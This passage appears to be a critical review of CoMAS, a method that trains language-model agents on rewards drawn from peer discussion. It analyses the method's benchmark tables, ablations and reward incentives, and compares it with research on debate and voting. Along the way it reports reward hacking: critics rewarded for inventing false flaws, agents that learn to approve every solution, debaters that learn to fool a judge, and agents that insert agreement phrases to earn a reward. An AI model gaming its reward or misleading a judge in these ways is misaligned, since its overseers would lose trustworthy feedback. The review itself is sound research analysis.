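In the main experiment, Xue and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 questions (600 in mathematics, 600 in coding and 800 in science). They compared CoMAS with self-rewarding training, TTRL and MAPoRL, an earlier method that trains debating agents. They replaced MAPoRL's learned scorer with a rule verifier, which gave MAPoRL access to true answers. The table shows the accuracy of one agent answering alone, averaged over five evaluations.

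| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | SciBench | GPQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7 | 51.5 | 69.8 | 54.5 | 32.3 | 26.4 | 61.0 | 54.2 |
| self-rewarding | 83.5 | 52.2 | 70.1 | 54.0 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 60.6 | 54.2 |
| MAPoRL, rule verifier | 84.2 | 52.1 | 72.1 | 56.6 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 60.8 | 55.4 |
| TTRL | 84.4 | 52.9 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 34.1 | 26.2 | 61.6 | 55.5 |
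| CoMAS | 84.7 | 53.1 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 62.1 | 56.2 |

CoMAS has the best average and leads on five of the seven tests, but the differences are small. Its headline gain on GSM8K, from 84.0 to 85.4 in a single evaluation, is seven more correct answers out of 500, and the gain across the five evaluations is 1.0 points. Even MAPoRL, which used the true answers, raised the average by only 1.3 points, so it is hard to tell a good reward from a mediocre one in this setting.

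Xue and colleagues take the small standard deviations across the five evaluations as confirmation that the gains are significant. But the repeated evaluations sample new answers from the same trained agents, so they measure the noise in testing and can't show how much a second training run would differ. The repeats also cover only the single-agent setup.

The evidence is better for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its trained agents beat the untrained ones in 27 of 28 combinations of test and setup, and tied in the other. Agents answering alone gained 1.5 points on average. The 28 results aren't independent, since they come from the same agents and the same seven tests, but evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain such consistent small gains.

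The comparison with TTRL is unfair to TTRL. Majority voting can't compare programs, so Xue and colleagues gave TTRL dummy rewards on coding and science, which make up 70% of the training questions. This looks unnecessary for science, because the prompt asks for a boxed decimal number, and majority voting could have compared those numbers after rounding. Dummy rewards can also harm training under REINFORCE++, because after normalisation a constant reward discourages every coding and science output if it is below the batch average and encourages them all if it is above.

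On mathematics, where TTRL had real majority votes, TTRL and CoMAS scored about the same. In the main results, excluding AutoGen, TTRL scored higher in four of six comparisons. It also beat CoMAS on MBPP, a coding test, in the table above.

In AutoGen, a framework in which several agents work through a question in conversation, CoMAS training raised GSM8K accuracy from 52.6 to 72.4. But the untrained model scores 84.0 when it answers alone. Putting it into AutoGen lowered its accuracy by 31.4 points, and training recovered about two-thirds of that loss. On all seven tests, the trained agents in AutoGen did worse than one untrained agent by itself.

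That gain didn't require discussion among several models, because CoMAS with a single agent gained 20.8 points. The 7B model, which already scored 87.4 in AutoGen before training, gained only 2.6. The 3B model probably learned to handle long prompts full of other agents' remarks. This is useful to someone who has to run AutoGen with a model that size, but the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning.

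### Without the critic, or without the scorer

Xue and colleagues removed one part of the procedure at a time. Without critics, agents scored solutions directly, and the average reward fell from about 0.8 as the agents became harsher. In one example, the solver found 0.323 moles of hydrogen, and the right answer is about 0.325. The scoring agent gave the solution a 1, faulting the solver for an approximation it had never made and for leaving out the container's volume, which cancels out.

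In the version without separate scoring, several critics each judged the solution right or wrong. The solver's reward was the share of critics who approved, and the critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another. Rewards climbed from 0.8 towards 1 as agents learned to approve everything, a failure that majority voting shares. In one case, two critics approved a voltage of 0.95 V when the correct value was about 16 millionths of a volt. One of them first said there was a calculation error, then reached the same answer and approved it.

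Both versions scored slightly below the untrained model on average, so CoMAS's gains don't come from just any training on discussions. It is less clear how much the full design adds, because the ablations used two agents, according to the paper's text, but the results table repeats the scores of four-agent CoMAS. For an agent answering alone, four-agent CoMAS gained 1.5 points on average, two-agent CoMAS gained 0.3, and the version without scoring lost 0.04. If the version without scoring did use two agents, it should be compared with two-agent CoMAS, and the gap is less than half a point.

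In CoMAS, the solver's and the critic's rewards sum to 1 in every exchange, so their average is always 0.5, even if every solution gets a 3 or the scores are random. Xue and colleagues therefore can't infer a stable training environment from an average reward that stayed near 0.5. The two cut-down versions lack this constraint, so their curves could move. An individual agent's average can depart from 0.5 if it wins more exchanges than the others, so the convergence of the four curves does show that no agent came to dominate. Separate curves for solvers and critics would have been more informative.

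### More agents and mixed agents

Performance generally rose with the number of agents. When one agent took a majority vote over its own answers at test time, single-agent CoMAS lowered the average score by 0.19 points, while four-agent CoMAS raised it by 2.02. However, the four-agent run generated 768,000 interaction samples, against 48,000 for the single agent, so each of the four agents had about four times as much data to learn from. Training a single agent on 192,000 samples would show whether the improvement came from interacting with other agents or from having more data.

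Xue and colleagues mixed model families by pairing the Qwen model with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and compared this pair with two Qwen agents.

| Setup at test time | Two Qwen agents, average gain | Qwen and Llama, average gain |
|---|---|---|
| answering alone | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| majority vote | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| debate | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| AutoGen | 9.7 | 6.6 |

The mixed pair did better in three setups but worse in AutoGen, so the paper's claim that mixed agents consistently win is too strong. Still, we would expect the three gains if a second model family catches mistakes that two copies of one model both miss.

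### What ties the score to the truth?

Xue and colleagues also checked the rewards against a verifier during training, treating each reward as a judgement that a solution was right or wrong. Precision is the share of approved solutions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the agents approved. The last column gives J, the approval rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones, calculated here assuming that all three figures describe the same solutions.

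| Training step | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | 39.5% | 20.3% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 42.1% | 46.3% | 38.1% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% | 0.04 |
| 30 | 45.8% | 50.1% | 29.0% | 0.05 |

They read the table as evidence that rewards became more accurate as the agents improved. But approving solutions at random gives a precision equal to the accuracy, so precision rises whenever accuracy does. Precision was 1.1 points higher than random approval would give at the start, and about 4 points higher from step 5 onwards, with no clear trend over those later steps. Recall fell by nine points after step 10. At the end, half of the approved solutions were wrong and the agents failed to approve 71% of the correct ones.

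A J of 0.05 is very low compared with about 0.85 for the answer-matching programs discussed earlier. A small positive J is consistent with CoMAS's small gains, but a slight change in the agents' behavior could make it negative.

The critic's incentives explain part of the weakness. Finding no flaw in a correct solution makes a score of 3 likely, which gives the critic a reward of 0. If the critic instead invents a plausible flaw and the scoring agent accepts it, the critic receives 0.5 or 1. More than half of the solutions were wrong throughout training, so critics could often be rewarded for pointing out real errors. As solvers improve, a larger share of the critic's reward has to come from false objections, and each one that succeeds takes reward away from a correct solution.

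The reward doesn't train the scoring agent to judge well, because every readable score gets the same reward. Rewarding correct verdicts would require knowing which ones are correct. The agent's accuracy therefore depends on what the model could already do and on whatever it learns from its turns as solver and critic.

### Persuading a weaker judge

Researchers who study debate as a way to supervise AI have worked on this problem for longer. In the standard design, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that lies are easier to attack than to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) supports this by showing that more persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy, while a more persuasive lone adviser lowered it. Even with debate, non-expert judges reached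 only 75.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for experts.

CoMAS falls somewhere between the two designs. The critic critiques a written solution, but the solver can't reply before the score is given, so a false objection goes unchallenged.

Studies disagree about how much debate helps a model acting as judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the second change could be chance (p = 0.068). These figures don't adjust for what each judge believed beforehand. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a weaker judge that labels a stronger model's answers for training, which is the use closest to CoMAS. The paper also cites earlier scaling work in which debate did better than three other oversight games at a given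 gap in ability, but every method got worse as the gap widened.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) went further and trained a policy on the judge's verdicts, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Debate kept the judge's performance stable, while training without it led to more reward hacking. But accuracy levelled off below what a rule verifier achieved, and debate needed more training steps to reach its peak. An agent tasked with convincing the judge of the truth improved slowly. The researchers expect that, with current models, debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. CoMAS's agents face few restrictions beyond the prompt, and its main run had no KL penalty, so 30 steps without an obvious collapse are weak evidence that longer training would also avoid one.

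### Mistakes that all the agents share

If all the agents make the same mistake, the solver gives the wrong answer, the critic raises no objection and the scoring agent awards a 3, the highest possible reward. How often this happens depends on how much the agents' mistakes overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different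 companies, which suggests that mixing model families may help less as models improve.

They also used one model's answers to grade others. The grader underrated models stronger than itself and overrated weaker ones, because it marked the weaker models' wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An agent that scores its peers in CoMAS has the same problem.

The overlap can be even larger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A perfect judge of the discussion could therefore score much higher than the vote, but it would need to recognise the right answer when most of the models choose another.

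Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no method of polling models that consistently beat a single answer on questions about facts, common sense and future events. They tried simple votes, votes weighted by confidence, and a rule that favours answers more popular than the models predict. Different models made correlated choices even when they were given random strings of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, so some of their agreement had nothing to do with knowledge.

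These results probably overstate the problem for mathematics because they come from yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. When several models missed a MATH question, they gave the same wrong answer in 53% of cases, so a second model could still catch many errors.

### Is a debate worth more than a vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five agents answered a question, read one another's answers, revised their own and then voted. The paper compared this with a vote on their first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single agent averaged 72.1% over seven tests, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote on first answers 76.9%.

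That gap comes from one test, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Over the other six tests, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With a Llama model, the vote stayed about two points ahead even with arithmetic excluded. At best, debate was roughly as good as voting, and it took more computation.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of belief. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 2, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds them to its weights. On average this adds 3 and 2, giving 6 and 4, which is still 60%. Individual debates can move the belief towards the truth or away from it, but its expected value stays at 60%, which makes the belief a martingale.

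The agents in this model count answers but don't weigh reasons, so the model leaves out what discussion is supposed to contribute. It does show that exchanging conclusions isn't enough. Choi and colleagues also tried locking an agent's answer once it was right, which requires the true answer, and accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. Locking answers that matched the majority requires no labels, but accuracy reached at most about 76%, close to that of the plain vote.

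*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the outcome of debates as a training signal. In its method, MACA, three copies of a model answer, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The majority answer after the second round becomes the pseudo-label, and DPO then trains the model to prefer reasoning that reached that answer. The table shows the change in a single agent's accuracy, in points, for MACA and for training on the first-round vote.

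| Model | MATH: vote, GRPO | MATH: vote, DPO | MATH: MACA | GSM8K: vote, GRPO | GSM8K: vote, DPO | GSM8K: MACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2B | 18.0 | 2.3 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 15.9 | 23.8 |
| Llama, 3B | 5.3 | 3.4 | 12.5 | −22.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Phi, 4B | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama, 8B | 7.5 | 3.7 | 17.1 | −13.5 | 12.9 | 18.2 |

The two DPO columns are the fairer comparison because they use the same algorithm, and MACA did better in all eight cases. MACA also trained on prompts that included the other agents' reasoning, so better labels may not fully explain its advantage.

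Part of MACA's gain came from finishing answers within the 256-token limit. Training cut the share of unreadable answers in one set of debates from 13.8% to 0.6%. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persist without the limit. Their headline gain of 16.3 points on GPQA is less impressive than it sounds, because the model rose from 0.5% to 16.8%, still well below chance. They also acknowledge that MACA can amplify a model's existing biases and doesn't check its reasoning.

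### Adding outside checks to a debate

The original version of *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward from outside the discussion, using a verifier first trained to estimate the chance that a solution is correct. Several agents then debate, and each contribution's reward is a weighted average of its own verifier score and the average scores of all agents in later turns. With equal weights, a first answer that scores 0.2 but leads to second-round answers averaging 0.8 gets a reward of 0.5. An agent can therefore get credit for a wrong idea that helped the others, which neither a vote nor CoMAS's score allows.

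Park and colleagues also explain why the agents should train together. In a simplified game, cooperating reduces an agent's immediate reward and benefits the agent only if enough others cooperate too. An agent that trains with a fixed, uncooperative partner therefore learns to work alone.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee a discussion, however. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents trained this way stopped responding to one another and wrote only a final answer. The researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". This makes the output look like a discussion again, but an agent could earn the reward by inserting the phrases without reading what the others wrote.

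### What the agents know that a vote discards

Discussion uses the reasoning behind the answers as well as the final answers that a vote counts, and this can matter even among copies of one model. In the running example, a critic that finds the faulty step that led to 15 can take the reward away from the majority answer, provided the model is better at spotting the error than at avoiding it. Discussion can also score programs, proofs and explanations, where voting fails.

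Identical models with the same prompt have no private evidence to pool, because they differ only in what each happened to sample. Agents with different training, documents or tools have more information to share, but *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that both voting and debate can lose information compared with direct access to all the agents' information.

CoMAS relies on people for its instruction-tuned starting models and for its prompts, which define what counts as a fatal mistake. Its 2,000 training questions and all seven tests come from collections built for checkable answers. The claim that CoMAS works on open-ended problems, where discussion has the clearest advantage over voting, is therefore untested. To test it, people would need to judge the essays, proofs or advice that the trained agents write.
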